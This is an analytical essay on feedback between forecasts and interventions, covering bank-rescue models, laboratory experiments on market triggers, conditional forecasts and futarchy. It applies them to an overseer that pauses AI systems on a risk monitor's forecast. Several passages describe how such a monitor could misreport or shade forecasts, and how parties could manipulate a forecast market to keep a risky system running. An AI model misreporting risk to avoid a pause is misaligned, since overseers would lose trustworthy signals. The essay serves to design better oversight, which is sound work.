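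There is some evidence of this pattern in banking. Bond and colleagues cite research finding that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor results in supervisory examinations, as expected if investors took a bad result to mean that help was coming. Other studies they cite found that the price of bank debt was only weakly linked to risk when government support was more likely.

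### How good the overseer's signal must be

Bond and colleagues' second proposition generalises the example. It assumes a security whose payoff is convex, which means that its value rises faster and faster as the fundamental improves, and a gain from intervention that changes little with the fundamental. Shares are convex because shareholders can lose no more than they put in, while all the gains above the firm's debts belong to them. The result depends on κ:

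- If κ is less than half of T at the cut-off, there is an equilibrium in which the overseer always takes the preferred action. If κ is small enough, it is the only equilibrium. If κ is close to half of T, there are others.
- If κ is more than half of T at the cut-off, no equilibrium gives the overseer the preferred action in every case. For somewhat larger κ, no equilibrium exists at all. When T is constant, as in the example, the two limits coincide, so there is no equilibrium once κ exceeds 10.

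According to the third proposition, the extra equilibria with a convex security always involve some intervention at firms that don't need it. Suppose a share is worth θ²/100, the cut-off is still 50, T is still 20 and κ is 9.5. A firm with a fundamental of 52 should be left alone. If traders expect it to be, its shares trade at 27, the same price as shares of a firm at 32 that is about to be rescued. The two fundamentals are 20 apart, so the overseer can always tell the firms apart.

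If traders think that the overseer might rescue the firm at 52 by mistake, its share price rises to 34.3, the same as the price of a rescued firm at 38.5. Because their fundamentals differ by only 13.5, the overseer can no longer always tell the two firms apart. If failing to rescue the weaker firm would be the worse mistake, the overseer intervenes when in doubt. It therefore rescues the firm at 52 unnecessarily 29% of the time, which is exactly the probability that justifies the higher price, so the traders' suspicion proves correct.

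If a security is concave, meaning its value levels off as the fundamental improves, the extra equilibria instead involve too little intervention. Debt often has this shape, since lenders receive no more than the firm owes them. A regulator who watches bond prices may therefore make the opposite mistake from one who watches share prices, even if both have equally good information.

### When nobody will name a price

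A model of a market can lack an equilibrium, as happens here when the overseer has no private signal. If two fundamentals had the same price, the overseer would have to treat them alike. The securities would then have different values, so their prices would have to differ. Every fundamental must therefore have its own price. But the overseer could then read the fundamental from the price and would always take the preferred action. That would give firms at 40 and 60 the same price, which has already been ruled out.

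Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade. They add a market maker, a dealer who knows the fundamental and can either name a price at which anyone may buy or sell, or name none. With the cut-off at 50 and T at 20, in one equilibrium the dealer names no price when the fundamental is between 40 and 60.

Suppose the fundamental is 55. If the dealer quotes 62, the overseer concludes that the firm is healthy and leaves it alone. The security is then worth only 55, and traders profit by selling it to the dealer. If the dealer quotes 58, the overseer concludes that the firm is at 38 and rescues it. The security is then worth 75, and traders profit by buying it from the dealer. The dealer would lose either way, so it stays out of the market. The overseer can infer from the missing price that the fundamental is between 40 and 60, but not whether it is above or below 50, which it needs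 to know to decide whether to rescue the firm.

Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, finds that the problem survives in a more realistic market, where prices are noisy because some people trade for reasons unrelated to the firm. Roughly, prices can be informative only if the asset's value, including the effect of the policy maker's response, moves consistently in one direction as traders' information becomes more favorable. Siemroth also finds that noise sometimes helps. In a setting like Bernanke and Woodford's, a noisy price does not reveal everything informed traders know, so they can still profit by trading on it, and their trading makes the price informative.

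### Four possible remedies

Bond and colleagues test four ways for an overseer to learn more from prices. One is to watch several securities. An equilibrium with too much intervention can exist only with a convex security, and one with too little only with a concave security. An overseer who watches both shares and suitable debt is therefore left with only the preferred equilibrium, as long as κ is below half of T and both securities trade in well-functioning markets. If the overseer's signal is poor, the extra price doesn't help, because a rescued firm at 40 and a healthy firm at 60 have the same expected cash flow, so their share prices match and their bond prices do too.

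The overseer could also publish the private signal before trading begins. Traders would then know how the overseer would respond to any price, which rules out the equilibria that depend on uncertainty about the response. Again, this works only if κ is below half of T. Disclosure may also make the signal worse, since a bank may be less willing to share information with its regulator if it knows the regulator will publish what it finds.

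Siemroth's view of disclosure is more qualified. A policy maker's secret information adds to traders' risk, so they trade less on what they know. Policy makers whose decisions greatly affect the asset should therefore publish their information first. Secrecy can be better when policy gently offsets shocks to the asset, because it then reduces the overall variation in the asset's value.

The third remedy is a market on the intervention itself. Traders buy and sell a ticket that pays 1 if the overseer intervenes and 0 otherwise, so its price gives the probability of intervention. In the example with a cut-off of 50, the overseer can then calculate

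fundamental = security price − 20 × ticket price

When the security trades at 60, the fundamental is 40 if the ticket costs 1 and 60 if it costs 0. Bond and colleagues prove that the preferred outcome is then the only equilibrium, no matter how poor the overseer's signal is. If traders wrongly believed that a firm at 40 would get no rescue, the security would trade at 40 and the ticket at 0. The overseer would see from those prices that the firm needed a rescue, so traders can't settle on that belief.

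Such a market needs an intervention that outsiders can observe and verify, as well as accurate prices. In the running example, the untreated risk equals the forecast divided by (1 − 0.95q), where q is the probability of a pause. A forecast of 2% implies an untreated risk of 40% if a pause is certain, but only about 21% if a pause is 95% likely. When a pause is very likely, a small error in the ticket price causes a large error in the inferred risk.

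Finally, the overseer could commit to a rule based only on the price. Bond and colleagues prove that any such rule leads to the wrong action at least some of the time over a range of fundamentals at least as wide as T. The overseer can treat firms at 40 and 60 differently only if their prices differ, but treating both correctly would give them the same price. The rule must therefore get at least one of them wrong, and the same is true of every other such pair.

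For example, the overseer might always intervene at prices below 59, never intervene above 61, and reduce the probability of intervening evenly in between. Firms with fundamentals of 40 and 60 would then trade at about 59.1 and 60.9. But for any fundamental between 39 and 61, the overseer would sometimes take the wrong action, and at exactly 50 it would intervene half the time. Similarly, the gradual trigger for the AI system made correct forecasts possible by making the pause less reliable. Committing to such a rule avoids a breakdown of trade, but Bond and colleagues could not say in general whether that is worth the mistaken interventions.

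### Price triggers in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested some of these predictions using contingent capital, which is bank bonds that turn into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Conversion strengthens the bank by reducing its debt, and can raise or lower the value of existing shares, depending on the terms. Some economists proposed that a fall in the share price should trigger conversion automatically, because accounting figures tend to lag behind a bank's true condition. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) showed that such a trigger does not lead to a unique equilibrium unless traders expect conversion to transfer no value. But bonds designed that way could not penalise managers for taking excessive risks.

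Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, ran 34 sessions with 424 students at Virginia Commonwealth University. In each round, a computer drew an asset's value at random between $2 and $8 in laboratory money, and ten traders traded the asset for 110 seconds. Conversion was the right decision if the value was below $5. Conversion added $2 to the asset's value in some treatments and subtracted $2 in others.

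The experimenters compared three ways of deciding whether to convert. Under the fixed trigger, conversion was automatic if the median price was below $5. Under the regulator system, three student monitors saw the median price but not the value. Each chose whether to convert and earned $10 in laboratory money for a correct choice, and the computer carried out the decision of one monitor chosen at random. The third system added a market in tickets that paid $1 if conversion occurred.

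In ordinary rounds without conversion, prices were close to the true value, with average errors of 14 to 28 cents. In the treatment most like a safety intervention, conversion raised the asset's value. For this treatment, the theory predicts no equilibrium under the fixed trigger for values from $3 to $5, and the worst results came at the top of that range. When the value was between $4.40 and $4.99, the average pricing error was $1.41 larger than in ordinary rounds, and the trigger failed to cause conversion 58% of the time.

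The monitors made fewer mistakes in that range (34%), but many more just above the cut-off. When the value was between $5.00 and $5.59, they made the wrong decision half the time, 42 percentage points more often than the fixed trigger. Monitors who saw a price slightly above $5 often mistook it for the price of a weak asset that traders expected them to rescue. They also made mistakes over a much wider range of values, as the theory predicts.

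The ticket market helped the monitors, but not at the values where they most needed help. It cut pricing errors by 70 cents or more for values between $3 and $5, and it reduced wrong decisions in four of the six value ranges the experimenters compared. Tickets cost at least 77 cents on average when the value was below $5, and no more than 14 cents when it was $5.60 or more. Between $5.00 and $5.59 they cost 52 cents, so the monitors could learn almost nothing from the price and were wrong about as often as before.

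This is consistent with Bond and colleagues' proof, which assumes that traders know the fundamental exactly. The experimenters made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of the ten traders to give people a reason to trade, and no trader knew which group they were in. Some traders therefore couldn't tell at first whether conversion was warranted in cases close to the cut-off. Real traders are likely to be at least as uncertain, so a market on the intervention will probably be least informative in borderline cases.

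Monitors also made mistakes where the theory predicts none. When conversion lowered the asset's value, they should have been able to work out the value from the price. They still made the wrong decision 45% of the time for values between $5.00 and $5.59, apparently because many converted whenever the price was below $5. The fixed trigger was wrong 67% of the time in the same range.

Davis and colleagues concluded that the fixed trigger performed no worse overall than a regulator with discretion, and that its mistakes were preferable because they fell mostly near the cut-off. In a follow-up experiment by Davis and Prescott (2017), which of the two made fewer mistakes depended on how conversion affected the value of existing shares. When conversion lowered it, regulators made fewer mistakes, particularly if they had a private signal. When conversion raised it, the fixed trigger made fewer,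 even compared with regulators who had a private signal or could delay their decision.

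## How the prospect of intervention changes what forecasters learn and report

In Bond and colleagues' model of rescue, traders already know the firm's condition. Real forecasters must decide how much to investigate and how much of what they find to reveal, and an expected intervention can change both decisions. An overseer may therefore receive little information even if it could interpret an honest forecast perfectly. Prediction markets have successfully forecast elections and project deadlines, but Siemroth notes that most of the evidence comes from settings where traders did not expect anyone to react to prices.

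### Less reason to investigate

Suppose half of all AI systems have a 40% risk of causing harm if nobody intervenes, the other half have a 4% risk, and traders can't tell which is which without investigating. For each system, they trade a contract that pays $100 if it causes harm. If nobody would ever intervene, the contract costs $22. A trader who finds out which kind of system it is can make an average of $18 per contract, by buying if the system is dangerous and selling if it is safe.

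Now suppose the overseer has its own inspectors and will pause every dangerous system, which cuts their risk to 2%. The contract is then worth $2 for a dangerous system and $4 for a safe one, so it costs $3, and the same knowledge earns only $1. An investigation that costs $5 per contract is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) describe this as one of three ways in which helping troubled firms can make prices less informative. The other two are that prices can be hard to interpret, even when traders know everything, and that traders may change how boldly they trade. In a model of China's financial markets, Brunnermeier and coauthors find that intervention can also lead investors to study the government's next move and ignore the fundamentals altogether.

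Forecasters can lose the incentive to learn even without a market. If the overseer pays a monitor according to its Brier score and nobody intervenes, the monitor reduces its expected loss by 0.0324 by knowing which kind of system it faces. If the overseer uses its own information to pause the dangerous systems, the same knowledge reduces the monitor's expected loss by only 0.0001.

Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, models a single forecaster who pays for information and wants to minimise squared error. The outcome is the sum of an unknown state, a policy action and unpredictable noise. The policy maker has a private signal of the state and usually tries to cancel the state's effect. If m is the share of the state that policy cancels on average, the forecaster chooses the precision of its own signal, k, to minimise

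(1 − m)²/(t + k) + C(k)

Here t is the precision of public information and C(k) is the cost of the forecaster's signal. Precision is the inverse of variance, so 1/(t + k) is the forecaster's remaining uncertainty about the state. The factor (1 − m)² measures how much that uncertainty matters after the policy response. The share m equals μh/(t + h), where μ is the average strength of the policy response and h is the precision of the policy maker's signal.

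Expecting a policy response lowers the forecaster's effort, or leaves it unchanged, when m is between 0 and 2. It raises effort or leaves it unchanged when m is negative, because the policy then reinforces the state, and when m is above 2, because the policy then overshoots by more than the size of the original problem.

In Nieto-Barthaburu's example, t, h and μ all equal 1, and each unit of precision costs one half. Without intervention, the forecaster acquires 0.41 units of precision. With intervention, policy cancels half of the state on average, and the forecaster acquires none. At this cost, the forecaster stops acquiring precision once policy is expected to cancel about 29% of the state. If policy instead reinforced the state with the same strength (μ = −1), the forecaster would acquire 1.12 units.

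A better-informed policy maker also makes the forecaster investigate less, as long as policy does not overshoot. Nieto-Barthaburu cites earlier research finding that professional forecasts of US inflation and growth differ very little at short horizons, as if all the forecasters were using the same public data. This fits the model, but the forecasts might also be similar just because the public data are good.

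The policy maker in this model does not use the forecast. If it relied only on the forecast, and the forecaster knew how it would respond, policy could not cancel the part of the state that the forecast had missed. The forecaster would then have as much reason to investigate as if there were no policy. A pause, by contrast, reduces the whole risk, including any part the monitor missed. In the example with two kinds of system, the average untreated risk is 22%, so an overseer with a 10% trigger who knew only this average would pause every system. The remaining risks would be 2% and 0.2%, and a monitor rewarded for accuracy would gain almost nothing by finding out which systems didn't need the pause.

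### When intervention makes traders bolder

Intervention also changes the risk traders bear, which can make prices more informative. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, study this effect while holding traders' information fixed. One of their motivating cases is Citigroup, whose share price fell from about $14 to under $4 in less than three weeks in November 2008, just before the US government gave it extraordinary help.

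In the working-paper version of the model, Bond and Goldstein (2011) assume many risk-averse traders, each with a noisy signal of a firm's fundamental, θ. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, so the price is noisy too. The government sees the price and its own noisy signal, then makes a transfer to the firm:

transfer = φ × (target − government's estimate of θ)

When φ is positive, the government supports weak firms and taxes strong ones. Each trader takes a position equal to

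(expected value − price) / (risk aversion × variance of value)

Let c be the share of any change in θ that the government offsets because of its own signal, which is φ times the weight the signal has in its estimate. A trader's good or bad news about θ then matters only 1 − c times as much for the value of the shares. But the variance due to θ is multiplied by (1 − c)², which is smaller still, so the trader takes a larger position. The drawback is that errors in the government's signal create a new risk. Compared with no intervention, the informativeness of the price is multiplied by

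(1 − c)V / [(1 − c)²V + c²N]

where V is a trader's remaining uncertainty about θ, measured as a variance, and N is the variance of the error in the government's signal. If V and N are equal, offsetting 20% makes the price 18% more informative. Offsetting 50% makes no difference, and offsetting 80% makes the price 71% less informative.

The part of the transfer that depends on the price provides none of this benefit. Traders can see the price and allow for that part, so it does not reduce their uncertainty. A government that relies more on the price puts less weight on its own signal, which lowers c. For mild interventions, the price therefore becomes less informative when the government uses it. Bond and Goldstein's numerical calculations suggest that "mild" covers values of φ up to at least 30%.

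The government would do better to commit in advance to relying on the price somewhat less than will seem best once it sees the price. Shifting a little weight from the price to its own signal barely worsens its use of the information it has, while the price becomes more informative in proportion to the shift. Ignoring the price entirely would waste the information in it. Such a commitment is hard to enforce because nobody else sees the government's signal, so Bond and Goldstein suggest appointing a policy maker who is overconfident about their own information. They also warn against treating market prices as a substitute for bank supervisors, because a government with better private information relies less on the price, which makes the price more informative.

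The results reverse when the government makes bad news worse for shareholders, for example by closing weak banks. The government then increases traders' risk by acting on its own signal, so it should commit to relying more on the price. The same intervention can have opposite effects in different markets. A pause makes a contract on harm less sensitive to danger, but it probably makes the AI company's shares more sensitive, since a dangerous product is bad for the company and a pause adds to its losses.

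Whether the government should disclose information depends on the kind of information. If it publishes its signal, traders can predict the transfer, so the transfer no longer offsets the risk from what they don't know, and they trade less aggressively. Publishing the signal before trading, one of the remedies Bond and colleagues proposed, can therefore backfire when interventions are mild and corrective. Publishing the policy target has the opposite effect, because traders have no private information about the target and not knowing it only adds to their risk.

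A market on the intervention is also less reliable here than in Bond and colleagues' model. It gives the government a second price to learn from, but it makes the first price less informative, so the overall effect is ambiguous.

Unlike the loss of incentive to investigate, this effect works through the size of traders' bets, so it requires a market and doesn't apply to a single forecaster who reports a probability. The model also assumes a transfer that varies smoothly with the government's estimate, which makes it at best a loose guide to a yes-or-no decision such as a pause.

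### Shading a forecast when the response is uncertain

A single forecaster who has investigated thoroughly may still distort a forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) models a forecaster who knows the state and wants to minimise squared error, but may not know how strongly the decision maker will respond.

Suppose inflation would end up 6 points above its target without intervention, and the forecaster announces a gap of f points. The central bank accepts the forecast and lowers inflation by x points for every point of the forecast gap. Apart from random noise, the final gap is 6 − xf. If the forecaster knows that x is 0.5, the best forecast is the self-consistent one, 4, because the bank then lowers inflation by 2 points, which leaves a gap of 4.

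Now suppose that x is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Its mean is still 0.5 and its variance is 0.16. Leaving out the noise, which the forecaster can't affect, the expected squared error is

(6 − 1.5f)² + 0.16f²

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero when f is 4. The second is the variance caused by the uncertain response, and it grows with the forecast because a larger forecast multiplies whatever x turns out to be. The sum is smallest at

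f = (1.5 × 6)/(1.5² + 0.16) = 3.73

The final gap then averages 4.13, so the forecast is 0.4 points too low on average, but the expected squared error falls from 2.56 to 2.39. For a state θ, measured from the target, and a response with mean μ and variance τ², the general formula is

f = (1 + μ)θ / [(1 + μ)² + τ²]

So the forecaster shades the forecast towards zero, which here means towards the target.

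The forecaster shades more if the bank understands the shading. The bank then scales the forecast up before responding, which makes inflation more sensitive to the forecast. This gives the forecaster a reason to shade further. With the numbers above, the forecast settles at 1.8 when the expected gap is 3. The bank can still work out the state, because it knows that the forecast is always 30% of it. But someone who only compared forecasts with outcomes would conclude that the forecaster was incompetent or biased. If the variance of x is more than a quarter, there is no stable linear rule, because the forecaster always wants to shade more than the bank assumes.

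In this model, a forecaster who knows the response has no reason to shade the forecast, because policy changes average inflation but not how predictable it is. But the variance of a yes-or-no harm depends on its probability, so a monitor paid by Brier score may misreport even when it knows the trigger exactly. Uncertainty about the overseer's response is another reason to misreport, and an overseer can reduce that uncertainty by responding predictably.

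Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu motivate their model with the inflation forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the committee that sets interest rates, but they do not formally test it. Between 1980 and 2019, these forecasts were too high for long periods and too low for others. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, inflation tended to be about one point higher when the forecast was one point higher, as it should be. By the mid-2000s the relationship was negative, and in the last decade or so of the data it was indistinguishable from zero. The model can produce both patterns, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu acknowledge that many other things could too. The staff also start from an assumed path for interest rates, so it is unclear how much their forecasts anticipate the committee's response.

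### Trading to cause or prevent an intervention

Some traders care more about the intervention than about their trading profits. Ahnert, Machado and Pereira (2020), in *Trading for Bailouts*, a Bank of Canada working paper, model a large trader who knows whether a firm is in good or bad condition and gains privately from a rescue, perhaps because they already own many of its shares. The trader's payoff is

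shares bought × (value − price) + private benefit if a rescue occurs

The policy maker wants to rescue the firm only if its condition is bad. It sees only the sum of two orders, one from the informed trader and one from a second trader who buys, sells or does nothing at random.

The informed trader always sells on bad news, which earns a profit and makes a rescue more likely. Buying on good news would also be profitable, but it would reveal that the firm needs no help. Suppose the trader owns 1,000 shares, a rescue would add $2 to the value of each, and buying more on good news would earn $300. The trader then does better by not trading if that raises the chance of a needless rescue by more than 15 percentage points.

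Total orders reveal the firm's condition two thirds of the time if the trader buys on good news, one third of the time if the trader does nothing, and never if the trader sells. The policy maker knows this and gives less weight to the market. This leads to more rescues if the policy maker was already inclined to intervene, but if it was reluctant, the trader's strategy can backfire and make a rescue less likely.

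Ahnert and colleagues find that a policy maker can learn more by committing to a minimum level of support before it looks at the market. Support then depends less on what the market reveals, so the trader has less reason to hide good news. But some of the support goes to firms that don't need it.

Large traders without a private stake tend to hide bad news instead. Suppose a contract costs $8 and pays $100 if an AI system causes harm, and a trader learns that the risk is 40% without intervention. If buying pushes the price to $10, the overseer pauses the system and the contract is worth only $2, so the trader may buy very little. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) find that traders are similarly reluctant to sell a firm's shares on bad news when managers learn from the price and correct their mistakes. In *Selloffs, bailouts, and feedback* (Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor, 2017), informed investors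 avoid large, revealing trades in the bad state because intervention makes their information less valuable.

People who want to prevent a pause can also trade in this market. An investor who would lose $5 million if the overseer paused the system could sell 10,000 contracts at $9 to keep the price below the trigger. If the true risk is 40%, the expected loss on those contracts is $310,000, far less than the $5 million at stake. Other informed traders would normally profit by buying the underpriced contracts, but here they must avoid buying enough to cause the pause.

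These tactics require a market, but the conflict of interest behind them can arise without one. The Irish government asked Anglo Irish Bank's executives to estimate the bank's losses so that it could decide how large a bailout the bank needed. According to Bond and Goldstein, internal recordings later showed that the executives had lied. An overseer who knows how much an expert stands to gain or lose can try to offset that incentive through the expert's pay.

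## Forecasts of risk with and without the intervention

An overseer can avoid the circularity at the 10% threshold by asking the monitor for a conditional forecast and comparing the threshold only with the predicted risk if the system isn't paused. The 40% forecast leads to a pause, but the pause can't falsify it because it applies only if the system keeps running.

The same change fixes the example of the epidemic and social distancing. The forecast "100% without distancing, 0% with it" remains correct after policy makers act on it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends this format for disasters in general.

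The format has two weaknesses. The announcement may change the risk in ways other than through the pause, and even accurate numbers may mislead the overseer about what a pause would achieve.

### Every route from forecast to harm

Boeken and colleagues state exactly when a conditional forecast is safe from its own influence. The forecast may affect the outcome only through the action, and nothing else, such as a common cause, may link the action to the outcome. The probability of harm under each action is then the same whatever the monitor announces:

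P(harm | action, forecast announced) = P(harm | action)

They call this property forecast-invariance. To check for it, you can draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and trace every path between the forecast and the harm, whichever way the arrows point. The rules of d-separation tell you which paths still carry information once you know the action:

- Knowing the action blocks the path forecast → action → harm. If you know that the overseer paused the system, learning what the forecast was tells you nothing more about the risk.
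- Knowing the action does not block a path that avoids it, such as forecast → users' behaviour → harm.
- Knowing the action opens a path on which two arrows meet there, such as forecast → action ← inspectors' findings → harm. If the overseer pauses a system despite a low forecast, the inspectors have probably found a fault.

The action d-separates the forecast from the harm if no path stays open. Boeken and colleagues' first theorem covers diagrams in which the action and the outcome have no hidden common cause. For any such diagram, the following statements are either all true or all false:

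- The action d-separates the forecast from the outcome.
- Every system that fits the diagram is forecast-invariant.
- Every system that fits the diagram has a conditional forecast that is correct for all actions.
- Every system that fits the diagram has a conditional forecast that is correct for all actions that might follow it.

The last statement implies the first by a familiar argument. If some path avoids the action, one can construct a system in which a particular outcome occurs only when the forecaster hasn't predicted it. A given system with such a path may still have a correct forecast, but the diagram alone doesn't guarantee one.

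Suppose the company publishes the monitor's forecast of the risk if the system keeps running. If the published figure is 30% or more, users become more careful, which halves the risk. When the risk would otherwise be 40%, publishing 40% lowers it to 20%, while publishing 20% leaves it at 40%. Every other figure is also wrong, because the true risk is always either 20% or 40%, so the monitor again has no accurate forecast to give.

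The monitor could add the users' behaviour to its conditions: 40% if the system runs and users carry on as usual, 20% if it runs and they take care, 2% if the overseer pauses it. The theorem allows this because the "action" can be a set of several variables. But the list grows with every extra way the forecast can affect the outcome, and the overseer now has to guess how users will behave. Reporting to the overseer in private would be simpler. Boeken and colleagues mention another approach, used in Covid-19 forecasting in Germany and Poland. Researchers there forecast only a short way ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect, but forecasts that short give an overseer little warning.

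A vaguely defined action causes the same problem. If the overseer shuts a system down completely after a forecast of 90% but only limits it after a forecast of 15%, and both count as a "pause", then the risk after a "pause" depends on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance "may be hard to motivate" in practice. The assumption seems most credible when the forecast is private and the pause is precisely defined.

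### The number that nobody can check

Even when the condition holds, events test only part of a conditional forecast. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, a fully correct forecast is both observationally correct (right for every action that has some chance of following it) and counterfactually correct (right for every action that has no chance of following it).

In the running example, a forecast of 40% risk if the system keeps running and 2% if it is paused always leads to a pause, so outcomes can test only the 2%. Forecasts of 90% or 15% for running would fit those outcomes equally well. If the monitor instead forecast 5% for running, the system would keep running, and over many cases harm would occur far more often than forecast, revealing the error. A monitor may be able to gain by misstating the number that no outcome can contradict, and removing that incentive requires special scoring rules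 or choosing some actions at random.

### "We did not pause" and "we could not pause"

Suppose a system is equally likely to be in either of two states. Without a pause, the risk is 4% in one state and 40% in the other. Inspectors privately tell the overseer which state the system is in, and the overseer pauses it only in the 40% state. The monitor knows everything except which state the system is in.

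Harm follows in 4% of the cases where the overseer leaves the system running, because it does so only in the safer state. But if someone made the overseer leave the system running regardless, harm would follow in 22% of cases. Statisticians distinguish the two with the word "do", which marks an action imposed from outside:

P(harm | run) = 4%

P(harm | do(run)) = ½ × 4% + ½ × 40% = 22%

An imposed action, unlike one the overseer chooses, is not evidence about the state. The same distinction applies to pausing, which removes 95% of the risk.

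| | Risk if running | Risk if paused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given that the overseer chose the action | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| If someone imposed the action | 22% | 1.1% | 20.9 points |

Going by the first row, pausing barely helps. If a pause removed only 80% of the risk, the row would show 4% and 8%, and pausing would seem to double the danger. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives a medical parallel. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly at most.

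The 4% forecast is accurate, and announcing it changes nothing as long as the overseer relies only on its inspectors. The forecast becomes dangerous if the overseer mistakes it for the risk without intervention, sees that it is below 10%, and stops listening to the inspectors. All the systems would then run, and 22% of them would cause harm.

### Markets that refund half their bets

This distinction is central to a long dispute over decision markets. These markets forecast the outcome of each possible action, and their prices guide the choice. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, by the economist Robin Hanson, traces the idea to his 1999 article. He later named government by such markets "futarchy". An overseer deciding whether to pause a system could use one market to forecast harm if the system runs and another to forecast harm if it is paused. Once the overseer has decided, the organiser refunds all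 bets in the market for the action not taken. Bets in the first market therefore count only if the system runs, so in the two-state example their price should reflect the 4%, not the 22%.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. In its example, whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming US president and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. The price of a bet on an attack if Clinton wins therefore reflects this shared cause as well as any effect of her election.

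Dynomight revived the argument in June 2025 with the example of a Tesla board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Suppose a new chief executive would slightly raise the share price, but traders have heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. Firing Musk would make the rumour more believable. Traders may therefore expect a lower price if the board fires him, even though replacing him would itself raise the price.

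Dynomight proves that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the organiser still refunds bets whenever the price ends up below a set level. In the example with two states, one trader might think the untreated risk in the dangerous state is 40% and another might think it is 90%. Bets on running never count in that state, so both traders expect the same payments and make the same bids.

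Letting the market make the decision may not be enough either. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay almost $1 for a contract that pays $1 if it lands heads. If it turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

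Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, ran this market and arranged for the truth about coin B to be revealed 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that traders soon pushed coin B to 90%. The distorted price did no harm, since traders would know which coin was better by the time the choice was made.

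A second version, also Dynomight's, can lead to the wrong choice. The market may close without warning, and is equally likely to do so before or after the truth about coin B comes out. Bets on coin B then count 79.5% of the time (whenever the market closes early, and 59% of the time otherwise) and win 59% of the time, so a contract is worth 59/79.5, or about 74 cents. If the market closes early, the organiser flips coin B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but coin B would still have the higher price if its chance of being the heads coin were as low as 43%.

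The newsletter article describes such cases as contrived, because they need precisely known odds and a revelation scheduled before the market closes. This defence is reasonable for markets on elections or company strategy, but weaker for safety decisions, where inspections and incident reports routinely arrive between a forecast and the decision.

### Public information, precise timing and lotteries

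Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin markets are biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone makes the decision, and he proposes avoiding that sequence. *Decision Selection Bias*, also from Hanson's blog, recommends telling traders what the decision maker knows or letting people with inside information trade.

In the example with two states, the overseer could publish the inspectors' findings before asking for a forecast. The monitor would then announce 4% and 0.2% for a safer system, or 40% and 2% for a dangerous one, and these forecasts would be correct whether the overseer chose the action or someone imposed it. Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that use background facts in this way. If the overseer instead ignored its inspectors and decided on public information alone, the forecasts would be 22%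 and 1.1%. These would also be correct, but they would lead to a pause every time, including for the safer half of systems. Publishing the findings is better if the inspectors can still do their job when everyone knows that their findings will be published.

Timing matters because an overseer who waits may learn something new. Hanson suggests announcing when the decision will be made, measuring prices over a short, known period and paying for information just beforehand. If the date is uncertain, the organiser can open a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. These methods suit scheduled reviews better than emergencies, when the overseer has to act as soon as it learns of a problem.

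*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even when the market itself decides. Suppose traders are choosing whether to approve a bailout before a possible economic crisis. Approval would suggest that traders as a group expect a crisis, so each trader predicts a worse economy if the bailout goes ahead, and the market may reject a bailout that would have helped. The same could happen to a pause if people took it as a sign of danger.

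This argument is only partly convincing. If traders can see the deciding prices and adjust their bets before the close, they learn nothing new from the decision, and the price for the chosen action should be sound. The price for the rejected action is less reliable because bets on it never count, so a shared belief that pauses mean trouble could persist. The essay's field evidence is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether possible car features would interest customers if the company tested them, and traders were far too optimistic about the less popular features. The essay suggests that traders took a test as a sign of merit. But Ford later said it had never shown some of the features to customers, and it may have refunded those bets.

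Random decisions break the link between the action and what the overseer knows. Suppose a coin toss replaces the overseer's judgement in 5% of cases. The risk among all running systems rises only from 4% to 4.9%, which closes 5% of the gap to 22%. The essay therefore rejects small amounts of randomness as ineffective. But if the forecast covers only the cases decided by coin toss, it is exactly 22%, no matter how rare those cases are. The coin tosses also let some dangerous systems run and stop some safe ones, which raises the overall risk of harm from 3% to 3.4%.

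Hanson proposes a lottery that would randomly reject about 5% of the changes a market had approved, because dropping a planned change usually does less harm than making an unplanned one. The opposite is likely for a safety measure. Randomly dropping 5% of pauses would exempt only dangerous systems and raise the overall risk to almost 4%, but it would show that the systems the overseer wanted to pause have a 40% risk if they are not paused.

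Rare lotteries also make manipulation cheap. The essay gives the example of a contractor who bets to make the market price favour its bid. Bets count only in the 1% of cases that a coin flip decides. In the other cases, officials choose the bid with the higher price 80% of the time. The contractor's bets are at risk 0.5% of the time, so it could stake almost 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit. The essay concludes that no market can give causal estimates that people can also act on. This conclusion is too broad, because manipulation is a separate problem from confusing correlation with cause. But a company could use the same tactic to keep its AI system running.

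### Judging scenarios that never quite happen

Forecasts that depend on several conditions are hard to judge because events rarely match any scenario exactly. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, it asked several teams to project the epidemic months ahead under four scenarios, which typically combined two assumptions about one uncertainty with two about another, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

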